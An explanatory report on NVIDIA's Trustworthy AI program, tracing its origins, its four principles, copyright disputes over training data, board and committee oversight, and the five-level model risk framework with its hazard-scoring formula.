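# NVIDIA's Trustworthy AI program: origins, principles and governance

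## How the program began and when its principles were published

Trustworthy AI (TAI) is a corporate program at NVIDIA, the main supplier of the chips that other companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. It rests on four principles: privacy, safety and security, transparency, and nondiscrimination. The program covers the AI models, datasets and software tools that NVIDIA itself develops. Nikki Pope, a lawyer NVIDIA hired in 2020 to develop the principles, leads it. The earliest dated text with the substance of all four principles is an annual report from 2023. NVIDIA's reports from that period give no launch date, so the program's history between 2020 and 2023 has to be pieced together, mostly from the company's yearly reporting.

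### The company and its calendar

Jensen Huang, still the chief executive, founded NVIDIA with two colleagues in 1993. The company became known in video games for the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that does many calculations in parallel. In 2006 it released CUDA, programming software that let scientists use the same chips for work other than graphics. Neural networks need this kind of parallel arithmetic. NVIDIA traces the current AI boom to 2012, when researchers used two of its GPUs to train AlexNet, an image-recognition model that far outperformed its rivals.

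In its corporate responsibility report for the year to January 2021, NVIDIA (2021) described four large markets: gaming, professional visualization, data centers and cars. By the year to January 2025, data centers brought in $115.2 billion of the company's $130.5 billion in revenue, or about 88%. NVIDIA also publishes its own AI models. In *AI Mythbusting*, an episode of the podcast Tech'ed Up, Pope told a lay audience that the company builds platforms, makes the processors, builds its own models and builds models for customers. A program about models therefore covers a small part of what NVIDIA, as a chip company, sells.

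NVIDIA's fiscal year ends in late January and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal year 2026 (FY26) ran from January 27, 2025 to January 25, 2026, so nearly all of it fell in 2025. Similarly, when NVIDIA writes "in March of FY24", it means March 2023. The company's responsibility reports come out some months after each fiscal year closes and sometimes mention later events.

### Where the phrase came from

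The phrase "trustworthy AI", which NVIDIA did not coin, entered public policy chiefly through the European Commission. The Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and in April 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, with seven requirements for AI systems. A month later the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of them rich democracies, adopted principles for AI that is "innovative and trustworthy".

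American agencies adopted the same vocabulary. In July 2021 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, asked the public to comment on a planned framework for managing AI risk. Route Fifty's *NIST seeks input on AI risk management framework* (2021) reported that the agency's list of what makes AI trustworthy included accuracy, explainability, reliability, privacy, safety, security and the reduction of harmful bias. All four of NVIDIA's eventual themes were therefore widely used before the company published its principles. In its FY21 report, NVIDIA named US, EU and OECD guidelines as texts it had considered.

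### A new post and a new name

The program had a loose predecessor in "Societal Impacts of AI", a topic in NVIDIA's report for FY20 (NVIDIA, 2020) that covered self-driving car safety, medical imaging and, in a few paragraphs, bias and privacy. The full board of directors received a briefing on the topic that year. The company also took part in a study of risk-assessment algorithms in criminal justice through the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and researchers together. But the topic had no principles of its own and no named leader, and NVIDIA did not call it "trustworthy AI".

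That changed during FY21. NVIDIA created a post, head of AI and legal ethics, and gave it to Pope.

Pope came to the subject through criminal justice. Around 2005 Pope joined the advisory board of the Northern California Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. That led to academic research on the algorithms that courts and police use in bail and sentencing. Santa Clara University's *Nikki Pope*, a staff biography, lists an earlier career in management at companies including American Express and Comcast, followed by law school, the antitrust division of the US Justice Department and the law firm Cooley. Santa Clara University (2018) announced Pope's appointment as managing director of its High Tech Law Institute in June 2018. By Pope's account on the podcast, the move to NVIDIA began with a phone call from a former Cooley partner who now worked there. Pope has said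 that the job title was unfamiliar.

The FY21 report fits this account, though its section on Trustworthy AI does not name Pope. NVIDIA wrote that it had filled the new post during the year, and that the role was to develop "companywide trustworthy AI principles" and put them into practice. It described the work as in its early stages. The company planned to add an "AI product life cycle overlay" to its existing process for developing and releasing products, which would tie ethical and legal principles to the steps engineers already followed.

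In the report, Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, grouped the head of ethical AI with the heads of inclusion and of diversity recruiting as three posts "key to creating an equitable company". NVIDIA also renamed the topic "Societal Impacts of AI" to "Trustworthy AI". It said that this change and the renaming of a second topic reflected "both our management of them and stakeholder expectations". The company ranked Trustworthy AI higher than it had ranked the old topic, but not among its eight priority issues.

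The wording of the commitments changed along with the title. In the FY20 report, NVIDIA wrote that it shared concerns about "unbiased, ethical practices" and that its teams held themselves to "the highest standards of accountability, transparency, and explainability". A year later, in an otherwise very similar passage, NVIDIA replaced "ethical" with "trustworthy" and "the highest standards" with "risk based, fit for purpose" ones. The new wording was less sweeping but closer to how the program later worked, when riskier models received more scrutiny.

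The earliest firm evidence for the program is a hire in 2020 and the appearance of its name in print in 2021, neither of which amounts to a launch. In its FY21 report, NVIDIA announced that it had hired someone to develop the principles, but it did not publish them there.

### From internal principles to public ones

In its next report, which covered the year to January 30, 2022, NVIDIA (2022) stated that it had "established internal principles" and was working them into every stage of a model's life, from concept to retirement. It did not list the principles, but it mentioned a head of Trustworthy AI, a committee drawn from several departments, and teams "aligned with each of our principles". The last phrase implies that NVIDIA had a definite set of principles, with people assigned to each one.

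Most of the themes in the later list of principles already appeared in the FY22 report. It discussed the company's privacy guidance, malicious attacks against models, checks for unwanted bias in datasets, and model cards, which are short documents that describe a model's purpose and limitations. But NVIDIA presented these as practices and did not call them principles. The report also pointed readers to a conversation about the difficulty of building AI that people can trust, between Pope and Beena Ammanath, who led work on ethical technology at the consulting firm Deloitte.

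The company also became more specific about its outside influences. The previous year it had mentioned American, European and OECD guidelines in general terms, and it now named the EU's expert group and Singapore's Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework. It had also planned the year before to join a standards effort at the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, and now reported taking part in an IEEE working group on how organizations should govern AI.

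The FY23 report is the earliest datable text that contains all four principles. In it, NVIDIA (2023) committed to delivering models to customers that comply with privacy laws, are transparent about their design and limitations, "perform safely and as intended", and have unwanted bias reduced as far as possible. The next sentence refers to "our principles, which we share with customers and partners". The report covers the year to January 29, 2023, but it also describes a release of improved model cards in March 2023, so NVIDIA must have finished it after that release.

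The passage has the substance of the present list, but it has no headings, the order differs, and the sentence omits security in the sense of protection from attackers. The sentence very likely restates the principles, since its four parts match the four later headings and the principles come up immediately afterward. The change in audience is more definite, because NVIDIA had called the principles "internal" in 2022 and was sharing them with customers in 2023.

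The same report added the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights to the list of frameworks in use, as its third government text. It listed several new memberships, including the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes ways to record where images and video come from, and the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president. NVIDIA also reported piloting an internal AI Ethics Committee that year.

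The four headings are harder to date because NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI* page, where they now appear, is undated. The page's introduction cites commitments that the White House first released in July 2023, so the introduction cannot be older than that. The headings had appeared by August 2025, when the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index* (2025) copied them and the same introduction from an older address on NVIDIA's site.

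Pope explained the principles one by one in NVIDIA's *What Is Trustworthy AI?*, a blog post published shortly before the company's GTC developer conference in March 2024. The post defined trustworthy AI as an approach to development that "prioritizes safety and transparency for those who interact with it". Pope wrote that developers who take this approach know that no model is perfect and help customers and the public understand how the technology works and what its limits are. Pope then appeared at the conference on a panel about the ethics of generative AI, which Futurum Group's *AI in Context* (2024) dates to March 18. The principles were therefore public in substance by 2023 and under their present names by March 2024.

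NVIDIA soon also used the program's name for a set of customer terms. *Trustworthy AI* (2024), last modified on June 27, 2024, encourages those who build on NVIDIA's products to reduce bias and tell users about limitations, and forbids unlawful uses such as illegal surveillance.

### Pledges to governments and outside bodies

On September 12, 2023, NVIDIA signed the voluntary AI commitments that the Biden administration had drawn up. This was the first time in the program's history that the company had made specific promises to a government. Before then, its links to outside frameworks had consisted of naming texts that had influenced it and joining working groups. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) confirms the date and lists NVIDIA alongside Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Palantir, Salesforce,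 Scale AI and Stability. Seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had made the same commitments in July.

In its announcement, NVIDIA highlighted three of the eight commitments: to test AI products for safety before release, to guard models against outside attackers and insiders, and to use AI on large problems such as cancer and climate change. The White House meant the commitments to hold until regulations were in place, and Michigan Public's *These tech giants are at the White House today* (2023) likewise described them as a "bridge" to government action. The commitments included no penalty for companies that did not meet them.

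Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, testified before a Senate subcommittee the same day. He said the company kept internal guidelines for managing the risks of its models, and suggested that regulators had a natural role in checking new and exceptionally large "frontier" models. He also urged senators to keep AI tools widely available to startups and researchers.

In February 2024 NVIDIA became one of more than 200 founding members of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST assembled to help write guidelines for testing AI. Members contributed expertise but did not have to submit their models for inspection, so membership is evidence only of participation.

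The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each signatory promised to publish a framework setting out the level at which it would consider severe risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. NVIDIA was not among the first sixteen companies to sign. The British government later added it to the list of signatories, but the exact date NVIDIA joined is unclear. In 2025, NVIDIA published a risk framework that relates the risk remaining after safeguards to the company's Trustworthy AI principles.

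Around the time of these pledges, NVIDIA changed its annual reports, which have been titled "Sustainability Report" since FY24. NVIDIA (2024) put Trustworthy AI in a chapter called "Responsible Business", between the code of conduct and human rights, and it has stayed there since. In the FY25 report, NVIDIA (2025) cited the US voluntary commitments and the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. NVIDIA (2026) mentioned neither in the Trustworthy AI section of the FY26 report.

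In July 2026, NVIDIA's principles page still described its work on safe AI as being "in line with the White House Voluntary Commitments" and with other safety efforts around the world that it did not name. The company's latest annual report left out the White House commitments. That omission did not withdraw the pledge, and the page suggests that NVIDIA had not formally dropped it.

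## The four principles and what each one asks for

NVIDIA's principles page gives each principle one or two sentences. NVIDIA's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026* prints the same sentences next to a shorter list of what the company tries to deliver in its own models. NVIDIA promises less on privacy and transparency in that list than in the principles. Most of the practical detail comes from Nikki Pope's 2024 blog post.

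### Privacy

Under the privacy principle, AI should "comply with privacy laws and regulations" and "meet societal norms for personal ...". Companies already have to obey the law, so only the commitment to norms adds to what they must do. NVIDIA does not define those norms on the page, and its shorter list mentions only "relevant data protection and privacy laws".

Pope's post comes closest to a definition. Pope wrote that developers should consider what data is "socially responsible to use" as well as what is legally available. If a model relies on people's images, voices, artistic work or health records, its developers should check whether those people gave appropriate consent.

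NVIDIA offers two main technologies for protecting data. Federated learning lets several hospitals or banks train a shared model without pooling their records. Each institution trains the model on its own servers and sends back only its adjustments, which a central system combines. Confidential computing, which Pope's post lists under security, protects data while a chip is processing it. Ordinary encryption covers data in storage or in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data to work on it. NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips use hardware protections to keep outsiders from reading or changing the decrypted data.

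Both technologies help an organization keep sensitive data away from others, but they don't address how the organization obtained the data or whether the people concerned agreed to its use in training. Several disputes over NVIDIA's own models center on those questions.

### The disputes over training data

In August 2024, 404 Media's *Leaked Documents Show Nvidia Scraping ‘A Human Lifetime’ of Videos Per Day* reported, citing internal messages, that NVIDIA had collected videos from YouTube and other sources to train Cosmos, a video model then in development. A former employee said the instructions to collect videos also covered Netflix. When some staff asked whether they could legally use YouTube videos and datasets that academics had compiled for research, managers replied that they had clearance from the highest levels of the company. According to Digital Trends' *Nvidia reportedly caught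 scraping AI data from Netflix and YouTube (again)*, project managers discussed using up to 30 virtual machines to download 80 years' worth of video every day.

NVIDIA told 404 Media that its work was "in full compliance with the letter and the spirit of copyright law". In a longer statement that Digital Trends quoted, the company argued that copyright protects particular expressions but leaves everyone free to learn the facts and ideas in them. It added that fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a license, covers model training. NVIDIA did not mention consent in that statement, although many online videos show people's faces and record their voices, and Pope had raised the issue of consent for both earlier that year.

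The YouTube creator David Millette then filed a class action against NVIDIA for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, Cole (2024) reported in *Nvidia Sued for Scraping YouTube After 404 Media Investigation*. In November 2025, the owners of three YouTube channels also sued, accusing NVIDIA of illegally bypassing protective measures to take millions of videos for Cosmos (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI*, 2025).

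NVIDIA's defense in the 2025 case depends on a distinction in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The act bans people from breaking controls on access to a work, but NVIDIA argued that it does not ban them from bypassing measures that only prevent copying (Kim, *Nvidia Says YouTubers' AI Scraping Suit Undermines Fair Use*, 2026). In a May 2026 brief, NVIDIA added that the creators had made their videos freely available to anyone with an internet connection (MLex, *Nvidia pushes to dismiss amended US DMCA claims over YouTube scraping*, 2026). A California federal judge has since allowed a similar case against ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to continue, finding it plausible that ByteDance had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections (Law360, *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*). That ruling does not bind the judge in NVIDIA's case.

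Book authors have sued NVIDIA separately, in *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*. Their law firm, Susman Godfrey, dates the first complaint to March 2024. In it, they alleged that NVIDIA had trained language models on The Pile, a dataset that included about 196,640 books, among them unlawful copies of their own. They later added claims that NVIDIA had downloaded books from Anna's Archive, an illicit online library, and had given customers software that made it easier to download copyrighted books.

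Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026) reported that Judge Jon Tigar allowed most of the case to proceed on May 5, 2026. NVIDIA had argued that it trained one of the models, Megatron 345M, on parts of The Pile other than the books. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), the court declined the company's request to accept information from a website on this point. The judge also kept the claim that NVIDIA contributed to its customers' infringement by supplying download scripts. He dismissed a claim of vicarious infringement because the plaintiffs had not shown that NVIDIA could control what customers did or that it profited directly from it, but he allowed them to amend the claim. A ruling at this stage means only that the remaining allegations are plausible.

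*Nvidia Accused of Seeding Pirated Books via BitTorrent* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the authors suing NVIDIA filed a further amended complaint on November 24, 2026. They now allege that NVIDIA distributed pirated books as well as downloading them. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Seeded Pirated Books and Shared Them With Adobe, Authors Allege* (2026), they say that NVIDIA's file-sharing software uploaded pieces of books to strangers, and that the company shared books with Adobe in a project involving 250 million pages. The uploading claim draws on code that NVIDIA handed over in June. The authors do not claim direct knowledge that their own books were among those uploaded or shared.

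NVIDIA maintains that training on books is fair use. PayAuthors' *NVIDIA says its lawyers disclosed a further download* (2026) summarized an October 2026 filing in which NVIDIA acknowledged downloading data after July 1, 2024, from a source already at issue in the case. The filing's public version does not name the source. NVIDIA argued that the download did not justify reopening evidence gathering and would not increase damages. The admission does not establish infringement, but the download took place after NVIDIA had published its principles.

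These cases are about copyright, and a published novel is not usually personal data, so they cannot show that NVIDIA broke its privacy principle as written. They do reveal a gap in the four principles, none of which mentions the rights of people who create the works used in training. Pope's remark about consent for "artistic work" comes closest to addressing those rights, but NVIDIA's legal arguments rest on fair use and public access, which do not require consent.

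### Safety and security

The safety and security principle reads: "Ensure that AI systems perform as intended and avoid unintended harm and malicious threats." In practice, developers have to test for a system's own failures as well as deliberate attacks and misuse. NVIDIA has released software for both.

NeMo Guardrails is a layer of software that companies put around a language model to enforce their own rules while it runs. NVIDIA described checks at five points in its FY25 report:

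- **Input:** reject a user's message or mask sensitive data in it.
- **Dialog:** decide whether to call the model at all or to give a prepared response.
- **Retrieval:** filter the documents that the system looks up.
- **Execution:** check what passes to and from outside tools.
- **Output:** block or edit the answer before the user sees it.

The reason for having several checks is that an attacker who defeats one still faces the others.

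NVIDIA also offers garak, a scanner that probes a language model for security weaknesses and unwanted behavior. Human testers look for problems that the automated tools miss. For cars and robots, the company sells Halos, which combines chips, software, AI models and services into one safety system.

A model that works "as intended" can still cause harm. For example, a government could use an accurate face-recognition system to identify people at a peaceful protest, without any malfunction or attack on the system. "Unintended harm" could cover side effects that neither the developer nor the customer wanted, but probably not harm that the customer wants. NeMo Guardrails has a similar limit because the customer writes the rules.

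NVIDIA partly recognizes the problem. In the 2024 post, Pope acknowledged that people can use publicly available AI for purposes its makers did not intend. The post pointed to research on "avatar fingerprinting", a way to detect when someone animates another person's likeness without consent, which can happen even if the avatar model works perfectly.

NVIDIA addresses harm from models that work as designed mostly through policies outside the safety principle. Its customer terms forbid unlawful uses. In the FY25 report, NVIDIA wrote that an interdisciplinary team evaluated whether new products could be used in ways that conflict with its human rights policy. The company did not mention this team in the corresponding passage of the FY26 report, though the team may still exist. An assessment NVIDIA commissioned in FY25 also named "responsible product use" as one of the company's five main human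 rights risks.

### Transparency

Under the transparency principle, NVIDIA promises to make AI "understandable to people" and to explain, "in non-technical language, how an AI system arrived at its output". This is a demanding standard because, read literally, it would entitle someone who receives an answer from an AI system to an explanation of that particular answer.

The company's main transparency tool, the model card, describes a model as a whole. According to Pope's post, NVIDIA's extended format, Model Card++, covers the datasets, training methods, performance measures and license, along with specific ethical considerations. In later reports, NVIDIA includes explainability and privacy among those considerations. A card for a speech-recognition model might therefore list the languages in the training data and the model's error rate, but it would not explain why the model transcribed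 a particular sentence incorrectly.

NVIDIA released a set of improved cards in March 2023. It reported more than 500 models that met its Model Card++ standard in its FY25 report and more than 1,000 in its FY26 report. NVIDIA published the template for others to use in FY25 and began to automate the writing of cards. It has since added similar documents for datasets and whole systems. The totals are NVIDIA's own counts against its own standard, so they are good evidence of how widely the company uses the format, but little evidence of how accurate the cards are or how well readers understand them.

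Explaining individual outputs is much harder. In the post, Pope describes "explainable AI" as a set of tools that show how a model makes certain predictions, and concedes that no single solution fits every model and audience. Pope also recommends retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents and can cite them in its answer. Citations let a reader check the answer against a source, but they don't show how the model produced its wording or why it used one document rather than another.

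The shorter list in the annual report is closer to current practice. In it, NVIDIA aims to communicate transparently about "a model's design, capabilities, and limitations" and does not mention outputs. Model cards can fulfill that promise if they are complete and accurate, but they cannot fulfill the one on the principles page.

Training data is a test of even the narrower promise. Digital Trends recalled that at the CES trade show in January 2024, NVIDIA gave unclear answers about how it had trained a new generative AI product for games. When critics objected, the company repeated that its tools were "commercially safe". That may reassure a business worried about lawsuits, but it does not identify the training data. NVIDIA later wrote in the FY26 report that it had published several general-purpose models that meet the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act, including the required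 disclosures about training data.

### Nondiscrimination

Under its nondiscrimination principle, NVIDIA commits to reducing bias in its own systems as far as possible and to giving all groups "an equal opportunity to benefit from AI". A company can meet one commitment without the other. For example, an English speech recognizer might work equally well for every accent and still be useless to people who don't speak English.

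To reduce bias, NVIDIA mainly recommends checking and improving data. Pope's post names racial, gender and cultural bias, as well as bias that people introduce when labeling data. NVIDIA linked its model-training toolkit to Innotescus, a web platform that helps developers find statistical imbalances in image datasets. For example, a developer can see before training that a dataset has too few pictures of one group and correct it.

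The post also suggests filling gaps with computer-generated, or synthetic, data. Its example is a self-driving car with too little data on traffic accidents or storms. Synthetic scenes can make such a car safer, but the example is about rare events rather than groups of people, so it offers little evidence that the technique reduces discrimination.

The annual reports usually use the term "unwanted bias". The qualifier is reasonable, since a medical model may need to treat patients of different ages differently, but it also leaves the developer to decide which differences are unwanted.

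On its principles page, NVIDIA cites Te Hiku Media, a member of its Inception program for startups, as an example of equal benefit. Te Hiku Media created an accurate speech-recognition system for the Māori language and New Zealand English. According to NVIDIA, the language community built and owns the system. That makes the project a stronger example than a product offered to Māori speakers by an outside company. It also contrasts with the training-data disputes, in which creators complain that NVIDIA used their work without permission.

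A second project on the page, Signs, addresses access for deaf people. NVIDIA is working with the American Society for Deaf Children and other partners on teaching and on a public dataset for accessible technology.

This principle is hard to fulfill for small language communities, because they have less data and offer less commercial reward than English speakers. NVIDIA has responded by supporting projects such as Te Hiku Media's. This shows that the company's technology can serve a small community, but individual partnerships can't fulfill a promise to "all groups".

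### Comparison with the EU's seven requirements

NVIDIA names the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines as an influence. Four of the guidelines' seven requirements have a close counterpart among NVIDIA's principles, but the company does not claim in these reports to have adopted all seven. In FY25 it wrote that it used such frameworks "to guide" its software development, and in FY26 it changed this to "inform".

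| EU requirement | Closest NVIDIA principle |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None |
| Technical robustness and safety | Safety and security |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy |
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Nondiscrimination |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None |
| Accountability | None; the word "accountable" appears in the page's opening sentence |

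Even the matching entries differ in scope. The EU group's privacy requirement also covers data quality and who may access the data. Its transparency requirement includes telling people when they are dealing with an AI system.

Human oversight is the most significant omission from the four principles, given how people now use AI. Under the guidelines, people should be able to monitor a system, intervene in its work and overrule it. NVIDIA's human testers examine models for weaknesses, which is different from supervising a system in use. The omission matters more for AI agents, which Jensen Huang described in the FY26 report as systems that "plan, use tools, and act".

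The absence of an environmental principle partly reflects how NVIDIA organizes its reporting, which covers energy use and emissions at length in a separate chapter from Trustworthy AI. The EU requirement also covers AI's effects on society and democracy.

The page's opening sentence says that AI should "function in a transparent and accountable manner", but none of the four principles explains who is accountable for a system's effects. The EU guidelines link accountability to audits and to redress for people harmed by a system. NVIDIA runs internal reviews and lets anyone report a concern through a confidential hotline hosted by an outside company, but its principles do not promise a remedy.

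## Who runs the program and how models are approved

NVIDIA describes Nikki Pope, the head of Trustworthy AI, as an internal adviser to teams building AI systems, a role that doesn't necessarily include the power to stop a release. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) sets out who approves NVIDIA's models based on each model's risk. A committee approves models with the highest risk rating, and the leader of a business unit approves those one level down. For models with lower ratings, the framework names no approver, and engineering teams document their own test results.

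### Leadership and the ethics committee

NVIDIA's *Corporate Responsibility Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2023) describes a head of Trustworthy AI, a committee drawn from several departments, and teams for each of the four principles. NVIDIA's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) describes a head of AI and legal ethics supported by a single product team. NVIDIA had added risk teams by the FY25 report and kept that arrangement in FY26.

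| | FY23 | FY24 | FY25 | FY26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's title | Head of Trustworthy AI | Head of AI & Legal Ethics | Head of AI & Legal Ethics | Head of AI & Legal Ethics |
| Supporting groups | Cross-functional committee; teams for each principle | Product team | Product and risk teams | Product and risk teams |
| AI Ethics Committee | Pilot | Pilot | No longer called a pilot | No longer called a pilot |
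| Departments on the committee | Engineering, business, legal | Engineering, business, legal | Engineering, business, legal | Engineering, business, legal, research, public policy |
| Releases that need approval | Commercial | Commercial | Commercial and noncommercial | Commercial and noncommercial |

The FY24 title was the one NVIDIA had created for Pope in 2020. The teams changed more. In FY23, a group was responsible for each principle, such as privacy, but in later reports NVIDIA does not say who is responsible for each one. The cross-functional committee is also absent from the reports after FY23. The AI Ethics Committee may have taken over its work, but NVIDIA has not said so.

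NVIDIA reported piloting the AI Ethics Committee in both FY23 and FY24. In the annual reports, the committee only "advises" on generative AI, but under the risk framework it can approve the highest-risk models. The framework calls it an "independent committee". Every department represented on it is part of NVIDIA, so it could be independent of the team that built a model but not of the company.

NVIDIA does not publish the committee members' names, how often they meet or how they reach decisions. It does not report how many models the committee has reviewed, delayed or refused, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the process is. Even a count of zero refusals would be hard to interpret, since teams might fix problems before a review or the committee might approve everything.

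NVIDIA has trained other staff to apply the principles since FY23, and it added a monthly webinar and volunteer task forces in FY25. It gives no completion rates for this training, although its FY26 report gives them for courses on the code of conduct (97%) and on preventing bribery and corruption (99%).

### Oversight by the board

NVIDIA wrote in its FY24 report that the board's Audit Committee received periodic updates on Trustworthy AI. The company left that sentence out of the section on the program in its next two reports.

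The proxy statement in NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes three board committees: audit, compensation, and nominating and corporate governance. None of their listed duties mentions Trustworthy AI or AI safety. The full board oversees the "business model, including AI", which is broad enough to include the program. After evaluating its own work in FY26, the board also chose AI regulations and the uses of AI as two of its areas of focus.

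The Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee has the closest connection to the program. It reviews NVIDIA's sustainability work, including the reporting in which the company describes Trustworthy AI, and oversees its human rights policies. The committee met three times in FY26. The proxy statement lists board recruiting, trade compliance and shareholder proposals among the highlights of the committee's agenda, but not AI safety.

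In June 2026, NVIDIA answered a shareholder who had asked which committee was responsible for AI safety and catastrophic risks, among other subjects. It replied in its *2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders Questions & Answers* (2026) that the Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee and the entire board oversaw them with management, and that its filings with the US securities regulator described these responsibilities "in detail". However, NVIDIA's May proxy statement does not assign AI safety or catastrophic risks to that committee. The reply is still the clearest public statement of the board's role, but it concerns AI safety generally and does not mention the Trustworthy AI program.

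### Checks before a release

NVIDIA's developers register each model in an internal inventory. The next step identifies the legal obligations that apply to the model, and the company worked with an outside law firm to automate it. A dashboard then tracks which essential steps the team has completed and shows the model's current performance score beside a target. Before release, the model must meet a set of requirements and pass a dataset approval process.

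Until FY24, NVIDIA described these approvals as a condition of commercial release. In FY25 it extended them to noncommercial releases. This change was important because NVIDIA gives many models away. In FY26 it reported publishing almost one new model or dataset a day on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them. The company does not publish the dashboard scores or say how often models miss their targets.

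NVIDIA also reports "independent testing" of high-risk models with tools from other companies, and in FY25 it named QuantPi as one supplier. However, it lists this testing among the resources it gives its own developers, and does not say whether anyone outside the company runs the tests or sees the results. Using another company's tools is therefore weaker evidence than an outside audit.

### The five risk levels

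The 2025 framework connects these checks to a formal rating. NVIDIA wrote that it published a paper on frontier AI risk in FY25, which ended in January 2025. The framework's current text applies from August 2025, so it is probably a revised version of that paper.

The approval process begins while a team is still designing a model. Assessors rate the model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy from 1 to 5 each. The highest score becomes its model risk level, from MR1 to MR5. The table gives some of the framework's examples and the approval required at each level.

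| Level | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, translation | Responds to requests through a software interface | Engineers document test results |
| MR2 | Manufacturing, finance, education | Text generation, speech synthesis | Deterministic agent | Engineers document test results |
| MR3 | Healthcare, transportation, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers document safeguards and results, with periodic review |
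| MR4 | Defense and security | Biometric identification, many distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed assessment and approval by a business unit leader |
| MR5 | No examples | Many undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent without user approval | Detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee, such as the AI Ethics Committee |

Suppose NVIDIA builds a text generator for hospitals and runs it as a deterministic agent, which always responds to the same input in the same way. Text generation is rated MR2, healthcare MR3 and deterministic agents MR2. The model gets the highest of these ratings, MR3, so that the two lower ones don't hide the higher one. Averaging them would give about 2.3, which rounds down to MR2.

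At MR3, the hospital model would receive periodic reviews, but the framework does not require a particular person to approve its release. If NVIDIA adapted it for defense, the model would move up to MR4 and need a business unit leader's approval. That leader knows the product but may have a commercial interest in releasing it.

General-purpose models are harder to rate. A model with no intended industry gets the lowest score for use, so its rating depends on its capabilities and autonomy. It is rated MR4 if it has a "wide variety of distinct capabilities" and MR5 if it has a "wide variety of undefined capabilities". Simkin and colleagues do not explain how to tell distinct from undefined capabilities in a large language model, although the difference determines whether a business leader or a committee approves it. NVIDIA's annual reports do not give the number of models at each level.

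The paper acknowledges that such a simple method has reliability problems, but still favors it over a threshold based on computing power, the main alternative it mentions. The method accounts for how a model is used, which a computing power threshold misses. For example, the same object detector is riskier when it identifies surgical instruments than when it counts stock in a shop.

### Why safeguards do not lower a model's level

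Ordinary safeguards do not reduce a model's level. In the framework's example, a self-driving car's perception software stays at MR3 even if its perception is perfect and the car has backup systems. This rule keeps a team from avoiding scrutiny by asserting that its safeguards work, which a review should check.

Restricting how people can use a model can lower its level. For example, a team could test an MR5 model under well-defined conditions and then add technical limits that keep it within them, which could move it down to MR4. This is consistent with the first rule, because a restriction changes the use, capabilities or autonomy that assessors rate. The quality of the restriction is very important because the move to MR4 also shifts the decision from the committee to a business unit leader.

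Technical limits are easier to maintain when NVIDIA runs the model on its own servers. People who download a model may be able to remove its restrictions. Simkin and colleagues recognize that NVIDIA has fewer ways to reduce the risks of downloadable models, but they do not say whether such a model can qualify for a lower level.

### The detailed assessment

The preliminary rating also determines which parts of the detailed assessment a team must complete and which are only recommended. The assessment has five parts:

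1. Describe the product, the conditions in which it should operate and the people it affects.
2. Identify what could go wrong.
3. Score each hazard.
4. Choose safeguards.
5. Score the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards.

Teams identify hazards by consulting an internal collection that NVIDIA built from sources such as public databases of AI incidents. For frontier models, they also test extreme but plausible scenarios. The framework lists four hazards for such models: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Teams repeat an assessment if, for example, they significantly change a component or a severe hazard occurs.

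The framework scores each hazard with this formula:

**Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)**

Frequency ranges from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. Each of the other four factors is worth 0.5, 1 or 2, and higher values are always worse, so a harm that is hard to detect gets a high score for "detectability". The result can range from 1 (1 × 1 × 1) to 64 (4 × 4 × 4).

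Suppose people are very likely (4) to use a model to spread disinformation, the effects are intermittent (1) but begin instantly (2), and the misuse is hidden (2) and random (2). The initial score is 4 × 3 × 4 = 48.

NVIDIA's engineers could then add three safeguards from the framework's own disinformation example. Blocking harmful prompts might reduce the frequency from 4 to 2. Limiting how quickly people can make requests might slow the onset from instant to gradual, reducing its value from 2 to 0.5. An invisible watermark might make the output easy to detect, reducing the detection value from 2 to 0.5. The residual score would be 2 × 1.5 × 2.5 = 7.5.

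In the framework's example, a score falls from 49 to 5, but the published table cannot produce a score of 49. Each bracket can equal only 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4, so the highest possible result below 64 is 48. A score of 5 is possible, for instance as 1 × 2 × 2.5. The 49 may come from an earlier scale that allowed 3.5, since 4 × 3.5 × 3.5 equals 49. The error does not affect the method, but readers cannot reproduce the framework's only numerical example.

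The definition of severity is a more serious weakness. It combines how long a harm lasts with how suddenly it begins, but leaves out how many people the harm affects and how badly. An error that instantly and permanently deletes one person's file would get the same severity score, 4, as an accident that instantly kills hundreds of people.

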